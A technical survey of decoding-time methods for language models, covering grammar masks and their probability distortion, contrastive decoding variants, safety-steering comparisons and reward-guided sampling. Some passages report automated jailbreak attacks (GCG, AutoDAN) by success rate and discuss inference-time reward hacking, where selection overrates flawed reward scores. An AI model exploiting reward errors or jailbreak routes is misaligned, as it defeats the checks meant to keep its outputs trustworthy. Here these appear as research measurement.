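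The experiment ran each case three times at temperature 0 and got the same result each time, so the effective sample is only 20 cases. The comparison is between 15 of 20 and 20 of 20. An audit of the constrained runs showed that the mask excluded the model's top token at only 7 to 10 steps per output, or 0.94% of all steps. This figure understates the mask's influence, because each replaced token changes the context for the tokens after it. The constrained outputs averaged 916 tokens, compared with 1,227 for the others, and took about 3 seconds less to generate.

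### How masking shifts probabilities

A mask removes invalid tokens and rescales the rest, which keeps the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens at that step. However, it changes the relative probabilities of complete replies, because the mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely that ending is.

Suppose that a field may contain only "North" or "South", which the tokenizer splits into "No" + "rth" and "So" + "uth". The text mentions no direction, so the model would probably write "None" without a constraint. It gives "No" a probability of 0.9, but gives "rth" only 0.01 after "No". It gives "So" a probability of 0.1, and "uth" 0.9 after "So". Both first tokens can lead to a valid word, so the mask permits both, and the sampler picks "No" 90% of the time. After "No", the mask blocks "ne" and leaves only "rth".

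| | Unmodified probability | Share of valid replies | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9.1% | 90% |
| South | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 | 90.9% | 10% |

Let mₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. Masking then produces a valid reply x with probability

p(x) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ)

Sampling valid replies in proportion to the model's own probabilities would give each one probability p(x)/Z, where Z is the total probability of all valid replies and is the same for every reply. Masking favours replies with a small product of m's, which are those where it removed the most probability. The product is 0.01 for "North" and 0.9 for "South". Greedy decoding has the same weakness and would always choose "North". A server could record the product for each reply and flag replies with low products for review.

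Geng and colleagues describe a model that is about to write "89,000" in a field that must be a plain number. It can't use the comma after "89", so it may add too many zeros and produce "890000".

### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to generate whole replies without a mask and discard the invalid ones. The remaining replies have exactly the right proportions, but only 9.9% of replies in the example are valid, so each valid one takes about ten attempts. With a strict schema and a weak model, the program might never produce a valid reply.

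Grammar-aligned decoding, from Park and colleagues (2024), uses earlier attempts to correct its estimates of how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid ending. Every estimate starts at 1, which is the same as ordinary masking. When a reply passes through "No", the program lowers that token's estimate to 0.01, because only 1% of the probability after it was valid. On the next attempt, "No" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 and "So" still has 0.1 × 1, so "North" appears 8.3% of the time. After a reply has also passed through "So", the share rises to the correct 9.1%. In real text, the lost probability is spread over a huge number of branches, so the program has to generate many replies to the same prompt before its estimates become accurate. That may suit someone who needs thousands of test cases from one prompt, but it doesn't help a chatbot that answers each prompt once.

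Sequential Monte Carlo makes the attempts in parallel copies instead. With 100 copies, about 90 start with "No" and 10 with "So". The program multiplies each copy's weight by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at the next step, which is 0.01 after "No" and 0.9 after "So". The groups' total weights are 0.9 and 9, so redrawing the copies in proportion to their weights leaves about 9% of them on "North". Every copy needs its own logits at every step, so 100 copies take about 100 times the computation. Using fewer copies makes the result less accurate. With 10, there is a 35% chance that none starts with "So", and then every reply is "North".

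Weighted rejection sampling reduces the number of tokens that have to be checked. The program draws a token from the unmasked distribution, tests only that token and draws again if it fails. llama.cpp does something similar but without weights, which gives the same distortion as a mask. The weighted version also estimates m from the number of failures. One way is to keep drawing until two draws have passed and estimate m as 1/(n − 1), where n is the total number of draws. This estimate is correct on average. The estimates then serve as weights for the parallel copies. The method helps most when each check is slow, as when a compiler has to examine a partial program. It works badly when few tokens are valid. After "No", for example, it would take 200 draws on average to get two passes.

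Another approach estimates the chance of a valid ending before choosing the token. Ctrl-G, which Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, describe and extend, uses

q(v) ∝ p(v) · h(v)

where h(v) is the estimated probability that the reply will satisfy the rule if the next token is v. The language model can't supply this number without exploring every continuation. Ctrl-G therefore trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model with a fixed number of internal states, to imitate the language model's output. A program can work backwards through the simple model and the automaton to find h for every position. If h is wrong, the proportions suffer but the guarantee survives. An estimate of 0.05 for "No" instead of 0.01 would give "North" a third of the time, but h is still zero for any token with no valid ending.

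The computation required is proportional to the length of the reply, the size of the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states. This becomes prohibitive when a rule covers meaning as well as form. Yidou-Weng and colleagues generate household plans for robots, where the output must be valid JSON and the robot must, for example, open the dishwasher before putting a plate in it. A single automaton enforcing both requirements would need about 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory, because the state counts multiply. Meta-Ctrl uses one automaton for the characters and another that treats each complete action as a single token. The state counts are then added instead, which reduces the total to about 57,000 and the memory to 1.6 gigabytes.

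Llama 3.1 8B completed none of 100 household tasks when unconstrained, none with only the rules for form, and 47 with both sets of rules. All the plans made with both sets could be carried out, up from 1%, including the 53 that didn't complete the task. The comparison doesn't show how much the corrected probabilities contributed, because the second automaton also supplies preconditions and goals that the unaided model has to work out. Yidou-Weng and colleagues credit the reweighting, citing a separate test.

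These methods cannot restore an answer that the rule forbids. They would change most of the "North" replies to "South", even though the model's most probable answer was "None". Adding "None" to the list of permitted values solves that problem without any drawback.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that restricting the output format lowered models' performance on reasoning tasks. According to Geng and colleagues, *Say What You Mean* (Kurt, 2024), a reply written for .txt, attributed the decline to inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas.

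The two sides were partly discussing different interventions. Asking for JSON instead of prose changes the format, and it can also change the order in which the model generates its answer and reasoning. If a schema puts the "answer" field before the "reasoning" field, the model has to generate the answer first. The wording of the prompt also matters, since the model can't take the schema into account if it has no information about it. The mask is a third factor, and measuring its effect requires comparing results with and without it while keeping the format and prompt the same.

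Geng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Kurt's prompts to repeat three tasks from the dispute. Two of them were Last Letters, in which the model joins the final letters of several names, and Shuffled Objects, in which it tracks a series of exchanges between people. The replies had a reasoning field followed by an answer field.

| | Last Letters | Shuffled Objects | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
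| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

No engine did worse than the unconstrained model, but the gains are small. On the first two tasks, the engines differ from each other by about as much as the best one differs from the unconstrained model. Since all of them are supposed to enforce the same rule, details such as how they handle token boundaries may matter as much as using a mask. Geng and colleagues suspect that Guidance benefits from repairing awkward token boundaries.

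Newer tests of the mask mostly find small effects too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* compared three models with and without schema enforcement, using the same prompts, on 115 items drawn from audio. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. It raised the rate of acceptable JSON for two Gemini models but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, so a provider's "enforced" setting may not deliver a complete, valid reply every time. In a test on legal jurisdiction, Ma and colleagues added an enforced structure to a model that already had the relevant legal texts, and the number of outputs that met their main criterion rose from 96 to 101 of 180.

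Picard reports that Qwen3-14B scored 78.2% on a tool-calling test without constraints, 75.8% with XGrammar, 75.3% with llguidance and 80.2% with dotjson. Picard plausibly attributes the two declines to wrongly blocked tokens, but gives no margins of error.

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found a much larger drop. With constrained decoding, Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% correct on the first attempt to 35.0%, though some weaker models improved. A loss of that size looks more like a fault in one setup than a general effect of masking. Averaged over all models, first-attempt accuracy changed by about 3 points or less on each of the four tasks. On the simplest task, the constrained runs also used about half as many prompt and reply tokens in total, so the mask may not have been the only difference between the runs.

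An operator can avoid much of the risk by constraining only the part of the output that a program will read. CRANE, a 2025 method, lets the model reason in ordinary text and applies the grammar only to the final answer. Current engines also support this. XGrammar-2 can leave text unconstrained until the model writes a tag that opens a tool call, and llguidance's sample grammar permits any text in the reasoning section before it requires JSON. If the reasoning has to go inside the JSON, its field should come before the answer field.

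## Steering with a second set of logits

Masks can enforce a format, but no formal rule separates dull prose from lively prose or a false claim from a true one. Contrastive decoding takes a less direct route. It uses a second source of logits that shows the unwanted quality more strongly, and moves the main model's logits away from it:

z_new = z + a(z − z′)

Here z is the main model's logit for a token, z′ is the second source's logit for the same token, and a sets the strength. Wang and colleagues define the whole family by this formula. With p for the main model's probabilities and p′ for those of the second source, it becomes

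q(v) ∝ p(v) · (p(v) / p′(v))ᵃ

### Why the method needs a cutoff

Suppose that a large model and a small one both continue "The film was", and that a is 0.5.

| Token | z (large) | z′ (small) | z − z′ | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.604 | 0.413 |
| haunting | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 0.366 | 0.531 |
| purple | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.056 |

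The large model's logit for "haunting" is 1.5 higher than the small model's, which is enough to lift it above "good". But "purple" has the largest difference of the three, so it gains one logit relative to "good" even though both models assign it a low probability. If a were above 5, "purple" would rank first.

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ranked tokens by log p − log p′ alone, the ranking that the general rule approaches as a grows. They ran into this problem with real models. In one example, where "1961" was a good continuation, the token "NetMessage" got the highest score because its probability was 3 in a billion under the large model and less than 1 in 10 trillion under the small one. A good token can also score too low. Their tokenizer splits "unicorn" in two, and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the difference is close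 to zero and worse continuations score higher.

They correct both errors by applying the min-p threshold to the main model's distribution, which keeps only the tokens that are plausible under that model. With the threshold at a tenth of the top token's probability, the lowest logit allowed in the film example is 3 + ln 0.1, or 0.70, so "purple" drops out and "haunting" stays. After "unic", no other token can reach a tenth of 99%, so "orn" is the only candidate left.

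The formula would make sampling favor likely tokens more strongly even if the second source carried no information. If z′ were the same for every token, the new logits would be (1 + a)z minus a constant, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + a), or 0.67 when a is 0.5. The cutoff adds to this effect. A comparison with plain sampling therefore mixes both effects with that of the contrast itself.

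### Where the second set comes from

| Method | Source of z′ | What the difference should bring out |
|---|---|---|
| Original contrastive decoding | A much smaller model | What only the large model has learned |
| DExperts, one-sided version | A model trained on unwanted text | Text without the unwanted quality |
| Context-aware decoding | The same model without a supplied document | The influence of the document |
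| Classifier-free guidance | The same model without the prompt | The influence of the prompt |
| DoLa | An earlier layer of the same model | What the later layers add |
| ROSE | The same model with a reversed prompt | The opposite of the bad behaviour requested |

For contrastive decoding, Li and colleagues paired OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, with a weaker version about a hundredth of its size. Across their experiments, human judges preferred the contrastive text for coherence 2.6 times as often as they preferred top-p text. The contrastive text was somewhat less varied, most visibly in stories by a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, which scored 0.83 for diversity compared with 0.94 for top-p.

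O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the rule to mathematics. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second source and the strength a set to 0.5, LLaMA-65B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.0% to 56.8%. The baseline was greedy decoding, so more cautious sampling can't explain the gain. But accuracy fell to 44.6% when a was 1. A 7-billion-parameter second model also lowered accuracy, perhaps because it shared too many of the large model's skills.

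They also tested the cutoff without the contrast. When they took a majority vote over several sampled answers, the cutoff alone did not help, but the full method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0% with 20 samples. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the method lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 69.9%. The small model added only about 3% to the computation.

**An expert and an anti-expert.** A model trained on toxic comments differs from a general model in more than toxicity, because online comments have their own vocabulary and style. Subtracting its logits penalises all of these differences. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, therefore trained two models on comments from the same source, one on toxic comments (the anti-expert) and one on non-toxic comments (the expert). The formula then has three sets of logits:

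z_new = z + a(z⁺ − z⁻)

Anything the expert and the anti-expert have in common cancels out. Setting z⁺ equal to z recovers the single-pair rule, which Liu and colleagues tested as a one-sided version. They generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts and counted how often Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rated at least one of a prompt's continuations toxic.

| GPT-2 Large | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
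|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert improved both measures. Human judges also found the full method less toxic than unmodified GPT-2, but only by 10 percentage points, so the classifier's figures may overstate the difference readers would notice. DExperts guards against implausible tokens by applying top-p to the main model's distribution before adding the other logits.

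**A small model before and after tuning.** *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the three-set formula to imitate the effect of training a large model. The expert is a small model with that training, the anti-expert is the same model without it, and a is 1 by default. All three models need the same vocabulary.

| Llama 2 70B | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
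|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (instructions), win rate | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| TruthfulQA, informative and true answers | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap on average over five measures, but the results varied widely. It closed 53% of the gap in mathematics and more than 100% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Proxy-tuning seems to transfer the manner of answering more fully than the ability to solve problems.

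The terms can also be grouped as z⁺ + (z − z⁻), which adds the benefit of a larger model to a small tuned one. In three of four comparisons on code, however, the small code model did better alone than the large model it was steering. The small tuned model is therefore worth including as a baseline, since it is also much cheaper to run.

Proxy-tuning doesn't use a plausibility cutoff. After the small model had learned to put four hash signs before each mathematical answer, more than 99% of the large model's replies used the same format, although the large model hadn't been trained on it. A cutoff based on the large model's own probabilities could have blocked the hash signs.

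The second set of logits can come from the same model with part of its input removed. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a document that listed Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", the correct number when its training data ended. Context-aware decoding computes z with the document and z′ without it, so it favours answers the document makes more likely. If the document doesn't change the logits, the method has no effect.

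One of their tests replaces the answer in a document with a random name and checks whether the model repeats that name. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The instruction-trained FLAN-T5 11B gained much less, from 73.0% to 77.1%, and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on unaltered documents. Because the altered answers are false, the test measures faithfulness to the document, not accuracy. A system that retrieves unreliable web pages would also repeat more of their errors.

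Shi and colleagues point out that classifier-free guidance has the same form. It contrasts an image generator's predictions with and without a description of the image, or a language model's logits with and without the prompt. Wang and colleagues list other variants, including one that uses deliberately irrelevant passages to produce z′ and one that adjusts to noisy documents.

DoLa, the borderline case in the classification above, takes its second set of logits from an earlier layer of the same model, on the assumption that later layers contribute more reliable knowledge. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt that asks for harmful behaviour, then subtracts the resulting logits from the original ones. Both methods are easy to add to an existing system because they don't need a second model.

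### How DoLa and ROSE compare with prompts and activation editing

Developers usually test such methods for the quality they want to improve. Si and colleagues applied methods from all three of their levels to the same tasks and also looked for side effects. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct.

The tasks covered refusals of harmful requests (HarmBench), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), social bias (BBQ), general knowledge (MMLU) and open-ended replies (MT-Bench and Alpaca), which a Gemma model rated from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests, watermark detection and resistance to two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. These are the main results for the 8B model:

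| Method | Level | Harmful requests refused | TruthfulQA MC1 | BBQ | MMLU | MT-Bench | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.905 | 0.307 | 0.837 | 0.454 | 7.50 | 0.580 |
| Llama 2 safety prompt | Input | 0.975 | 0.361 | 0.739 | 0.284 | 7.85 | 0.055 |
| SAGE | Input | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.521 | 0.220 | 8.40 | 0.000 |
| Goal Prioritization | Input | 0.940 | 0.346 | 0.500 | 0.220 | 8.50 | 0.055 |
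| Intention Analysis | Input | 0.980 | 0.409 | 0.605 | 0.266 | 7.08 | 0.015 |
| CAA, refusal | Internal | 0.855 | 0.297 | 0.792 | 0.454 | 6.81 | 0.495 |
| CAA, sycophancy | Internal | 0.990 | 0.335 | 0.806 | 0.454 | 4.83 | 0.195 |
| SEA, truthfulness | Internal | 0.905 | 0.306 | 0.833 | 0.442 | 7.45 | 0.560 |
| SEA, bias | Internal | 0.070 | 0.330 | 0.726 | 0.465 | 1.01 | 0.990 |
| DoLa, lower layers | Output | 0.905 | 0.307 | 0.842 | 0.458 | 8.39 | 0.530 |
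| DoLa, upper layers | Output | 0.910 | 0.310 | 0.837 | 0.455 | 7.90 | 0.520 |
| ROSE | Output | 0.830 | 0.448 | 0.686 | 0.285 | 7.81 | 0.140 |

The input methods add instructions or examples to the prompt. SAGE, for instance, asks the model to judge whether a request is safe before answering. These methods made the model refuse harmful requests more often and resist attacks, but lowered its MMLU and bias scores. The internal methods, CAA and SEA, edit activations and were sensitive to their settings. The bias version of SEA worked tolerably on Mistral but left the 8B model unable to write useful replies.

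Si and colleagues conclude that output methods bring modest improvements with few side effects. That fits their results for DoLa, which had little effect on any model. It raised MMLU scores by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, far less than the standard error of about 1.6 points for 1,000 questions. Si and colleagues also write that only DoLa can improve MMLU, but their results show larger gains for the bias version of SEA on three of the four models.

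The conclusion doesn't fit ROSE, which had large effects in both directions. It raised TruthfulQA MC1 on all four models, but on the 8B model it cut MMLU from 0.454 to 0.285, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The safety prompt alone cut it to 0.284, and the two methods' scores were also nearly equal on Mistral. ROSE as tested uses a positive prompt for z as well as a reversed one for z′, so much of the damage to MMLU may come from the positive prompt rather than the contrast. Running the positive prompt alone would settle the question. On the 70B model, ROSE lowered MMLU further than the safety prompt did (0.488 versus 0.557), so the contrast may add some harm of its own.

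ROSE is meant to improve safety, but it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 0.905 to 0.830 on the 8B model and from 0.880 to 0.700 on the 70B. Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe replies are hard to elicit from Llama 3. If the model refuses even under the reversed prompt, z′ is high for the opening words of a refusal, and subtracting it makes a refusal less likely. An operator can check for this by reading what the model writes under the reversed prompt.

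The methods also differ in speed. On Llama 2 7B, the average response took 8.6 seconds without either method, 10.4 with DoLa and 19.3 with ROSE. DoLa's responses were about a quarter shorter, so its time per token rose by about 65%. ROSE roughly doubled the time per token, as expected from running the model twice.

Combining levels didn't remove the trade-offs. Si and colleagues tried eight combinations on Llama 2 7B, and none improved safety, truthfulness and bias at the same time. They rated the safety prompt with SEA and DoLa best overall, but this combination raised refusals of harmless requests from 40% to 83%.

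Several features of the tests limit what an operator can take from them:

- Llama 2 and this Mistral model date from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024. None of them writes out long reasoning before answering, as many current models do.
- The TruthfulQA scores come from the probabilities of ready-made answers, not from text that the model wrote.
- Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases, including single words such as "illegal" and "harmful". A helpful reply can contain these, particularly under SAGE, which asks for a safety judgement.
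- They generated the attacks first and then measured how well these transferred. An attacker who knows that ROSE is running could adapt to it.

The comparison also doesn't test contrasts with a smaller model, context-aware decoding or proxy-tuning, and it doesn't cover code, tool use or long documents. DoLa's weak results may be partly due to the prompts, since its developers included worked examples and Si and colleagues did not.

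### The dispute over images

Vision-language models often describe objects that aren't in the picture. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is meant to prevent this by computing z′ from a noisy copy of the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) uses a misleading instruction instead, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image the model attends to least. In each case, z′ should reflect the model's prior more than the image.

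Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the reported gains have other causes. They used POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have "Yes" as the correct answer. With greedy decoding, the model LLaVA-1.5 7B said "Yes" only 39.2% of the time on one subset. VCD raised this to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a subset where the model already said "Yes" too often, VCD made it say "Yes" even more often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The noisy image makes the model answer "No" more often, so subtracting the resulting logits favours "Yes" whether or not the object is there. On the first subset, simply changing close decisions to "Yes" gave an accuracy of 89.6%.

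When the model samples its answers, the plausibility cutoff also affects accuracy. In one example, the wrong answer "Yes" had a probability of 8.8% and "No" had 91.2%. A cutoff at a tenth of the top probability removes "Yes", so the model always answers correctly, even without contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of VCD's gain under sampling to this cutoff, but their figures put its share between half and nearly all. Across nine tests, the cutoff alone improved accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and VCD improved it by 1.3 to 2.8.

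Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the criticism to captions and newer models. They measured the share of 500 captions that mentioned an object not in the image:

| | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD with cutoff | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
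| SID with cutoff | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Cutoff alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate on every model, and the cutoff alone did better than the cutoff with the contrast in five of six comparisons. Each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences in the table mean little. Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size. On LLaVA, the rate was 51.4% with noise and 57.2% with VCD.

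The defence comes from *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which accepts that the usual scores mix several effects and therefore measures the contrast directly, before any cutoff. The test uses 2,000 images, each with a question that offers five objects. For each question, it compares z − z′ for the objects in the image with z − z′ for the others. A positive result means that the contrast favours the objects in the image. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on questions with one correct answer. It includes AvisC, a method that manipulates image information according to the model's attention.

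| | Contrast favours the real object | Accuracy, a = 1 | Accuracy, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

These results seem to contradict Bendre and colleagues, who conclude that the contrast carries no information about which objects are real. Part of their case is that VCD, ICD and SID all raise the logits of imaginary objects more often than they lower them. But a method can raise an imaginary object's logit and still help, as long as it raises the real object's logit more. In their figures for LLaVA captions, SID raised the logits of real objects by 0.85 on average and those of imaginary ones by 0.27. SID also favoured real objects on the other two models, while VCD favoured imaginary ones on all three. These averages pool different positions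 in the captions, so they don't directly compare two objects competing at the same position, but they are consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings on both SID and VCD.

The evidence for ICD is weaker. In Bendre and colleagues' captions, it favoured real objects on only one of three models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it lowered the accuracy of the largest InstructBLIP model from 21.8% to 12.8%. The gains on LLaVA may also come partly from sharpening. If z′ is a flatter version of z, z − z′ favours whichever object the model already ranks higher, which is usually the real one. Chen and colleagues report accuracy under sampling, where a sharper distribution helps too.

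The evidence against VCD is therefore strong, while SID and AvisC appear to carry some information about the image. For captions, that information has not yet made SID better than greedy decoding, which needs no second pass. *CRoPS* (2026) introduces a newer contrastive method and reports gains on several benchmarks. It gives running times of 215 seconds for plain sampling, 510 for SID, 550 for VCD and 652 for its own method.

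The criticism doesn't necessarily apply to text. O'Brien and Lewis's mathematics tests and Shi and colleagues' document tests both used greedy decoding as the baseline, so neither the cutoff nor a sharper distribution can explain the gains. For any new use, an operator can separate the possible causes by also running greedy decoding, the cutoff alone and, for a method such as ROSE, the positive prompt alone. If one of these does as well, the second set of logits isn't worth the extra computation.

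## Steering towards a reward

Contrastive methods push the next token away from something unwanted, without measuring whether the finished reply is good. A reward r(y) is a score for the whole reply y. It can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it can come from a model trained on people's preferences. However, a sampler has to choose each token before there is a finished reply to score.

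### The target distribution

An operator could aim for the single reply with the highest reward, but this would remove all variety and exploit any error in the reward. Most methods therefore put a price on moving away from the base model and maximise

E_q[r(y)] − b · KL(q‖p)

Here p(y) is the base model's probability of the reply y, q is the new distribution over replies, and E_q is an average over replies drawn from q. The KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the same replies, and b sets its price. Now define

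p*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the first expression turns that expression into

b · log Z − b · KL(q‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice of q is p*. A small b strongly favours high rewards, and a large b keeps q close to the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, point out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same objective. That method changes the model's weights, while the methods in this section leave the base model unchanged.

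*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example that can be solved by hand. A model has to add 2 and 2. It starts with PLAN 40% of the time and with GUESS 60% of the time. It answers "4" 95% of the time after PLAN and 55% of the time after GUESS. Otherwise it answers "5". Overall, 71% of its answers are right. With a reward of 1 for "4", a reward of 0 for "5" and b = 0.5, the weight of every right reply is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, which raises the share of right answers to 95% under p*.

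### Choosing tokens, or avoiding the choice

To draw from p* one token at a time, a program needs

p*(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) · V(x, v)

where x is the text so far and V(x, v) is the average of exp(r(y)/b) over all the ways the base model might complete the reply after token v. Ctrl-G's formula for valid endings has the same form. In the toy example, V is 0.95 × 7.39 + 0.05 = 7.07 after PLAN and 4.51 after GUESS, so the probability of PLAN rises from 40% to 51%. In a real model, the number of completions grows exponentially with the remaining length, and nobody can compute V exactly.

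FUDGE estimates V with its attribute classifier, and the program multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's prediction. If the predictions are right, the resulting distribution is exactly p* when b = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the attribute's probability.

ARGS avoids training a new classifier by using a reward model trained on complete replies. It applies the model to the unfinished text plus each candidate token, then adds the weighted result to the token's score. But training on only complete replies gives the model little basis for rating the single word PLAN.

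Controlled decoding, from Mudgal and colleagues, trains a scorer to predict the average reward of the completions, then computes exp(average reward / b). The formula for p* instead needs the average of exp(reward / b) over the completions. In the toy example, this difference puts PLAN at 60% instead of 51%, even with a perfect scorer. GenARM trains a reward model that scores every possible next token in one pass, without a separate call for each candidate. It can represent p* exactly, but only if training finds the right token scores.

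Other methods work with complete replies and don't need V. Rejection sampling draws a reply from the base model and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − R)/b), where R is the highest possible reward. In the toy example, this keeps every right answer and 13.5% of the wrong ones, and takes 1.3 attempts on average. The replies follow p* exactly, but *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of attempts can grow as exp(R/b). With rewards from 0 to 10 and b = 1, a model whose replies nearly all score 0 would need about 22,000 attempts.

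Best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring of its N replies. Soft best-of-N instead samples one of them with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/b), and its output distribution approaches p* as N grows.

Sequential Monte Carlo, also used to correct for masking, combines both approaches. With a reward, it multiplies each parallel copy's weight by the ratio of the copy's new estimate of V to its old one, and the actual reward replaces the last estimate when the reply is complete. Poor estimates therefore waste copies but don't change the distribution that the method approaches as the number of copies grows. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) mentions a version by Zhao and colleagues that learns these intermediate values.

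| Method | Does it reach p*? | Cost of one reply |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | If the classifier is right | A classifier score for each candidate token |
| ARGS | Not in general | A reward score for each candidate token |
| Controlled decoding | Not in general | A value score for each candidate token |
| GenARM | If the token scores are right | One extra model pass per token |
| Rejection sampling | Always | Up to about exp(R/b) replies |
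| Best-of-N | No, it approaches the highest reward | N replies and N scores |
| Soft best-of-N | As N grows | N replies and N scores |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | As the number of copies grows | All the copies, plus value scores |

### How far best-of-N moves the model

Best-of-N is the easiest of these to run, since it needs only finished text and a score. Its effect on the distribution is also easy to work out if no two replies have the same reward and each reply is very unlikely. Rank all possible replies by reward, and let u be the share of the base model's output that scores below a given reply. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N draws has density N · uᴺ⁻¹, and the average of log(N · uᴺ⁻¹) under that density is

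log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. The error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ if no reply has a probability above δ. With N = 16 and δ at one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats.

The formula overestimates the divergence when a few replies hold most of the probability. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability, and the reward prefers yes. For any N, the divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, which corresponds to always answering yes. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N.

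Beirami and colleagues also show that, judged by the same reward, a best-of-N reply beats one from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16. They cite three earlier studies in which best-of-N had a higher win rate than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same KL divergence. Where the formula overstates best-of-N's divergence, such comparisons would understate its advantage.

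Methods that reach the same divergence can still need different amounts of compute, however. Best-of-16 generates 16 replies to every prompt, while training is done once. N grows exponentially with the divergence, so best-of-N would need about 60,000 replies per prompt to move 10 nats from the base model. Choosing among blocks of tokens instead of whole replies generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with about a tenth of the N, according to Beirami and colleagues, but it needs a scorer for unfinished text.

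A cleverer selection rule can gain little more if the reward is accurate. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) pick N at random for each prompt by adding one to a draw from a Poisson distribution. When rewards are evenly spread, this method's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average reward.

### When the reward is wrong

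A reward model only approximates what people want. Among thousands of replies, the reward model is likely to overrate the one it scores highest, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the item's value. Choosing from even more replies then raises the measured reward but lowers the true quality.

Huang and colleagues tested this on tasks where true quality is easy to check. For each problem, they generated about 20,000 replies with a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and drew random subsets from these to simulate different values of N. They used four reward models of increasing size to select replies. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, as a percentage of the base model's accuracy, with margins of about 1.

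| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
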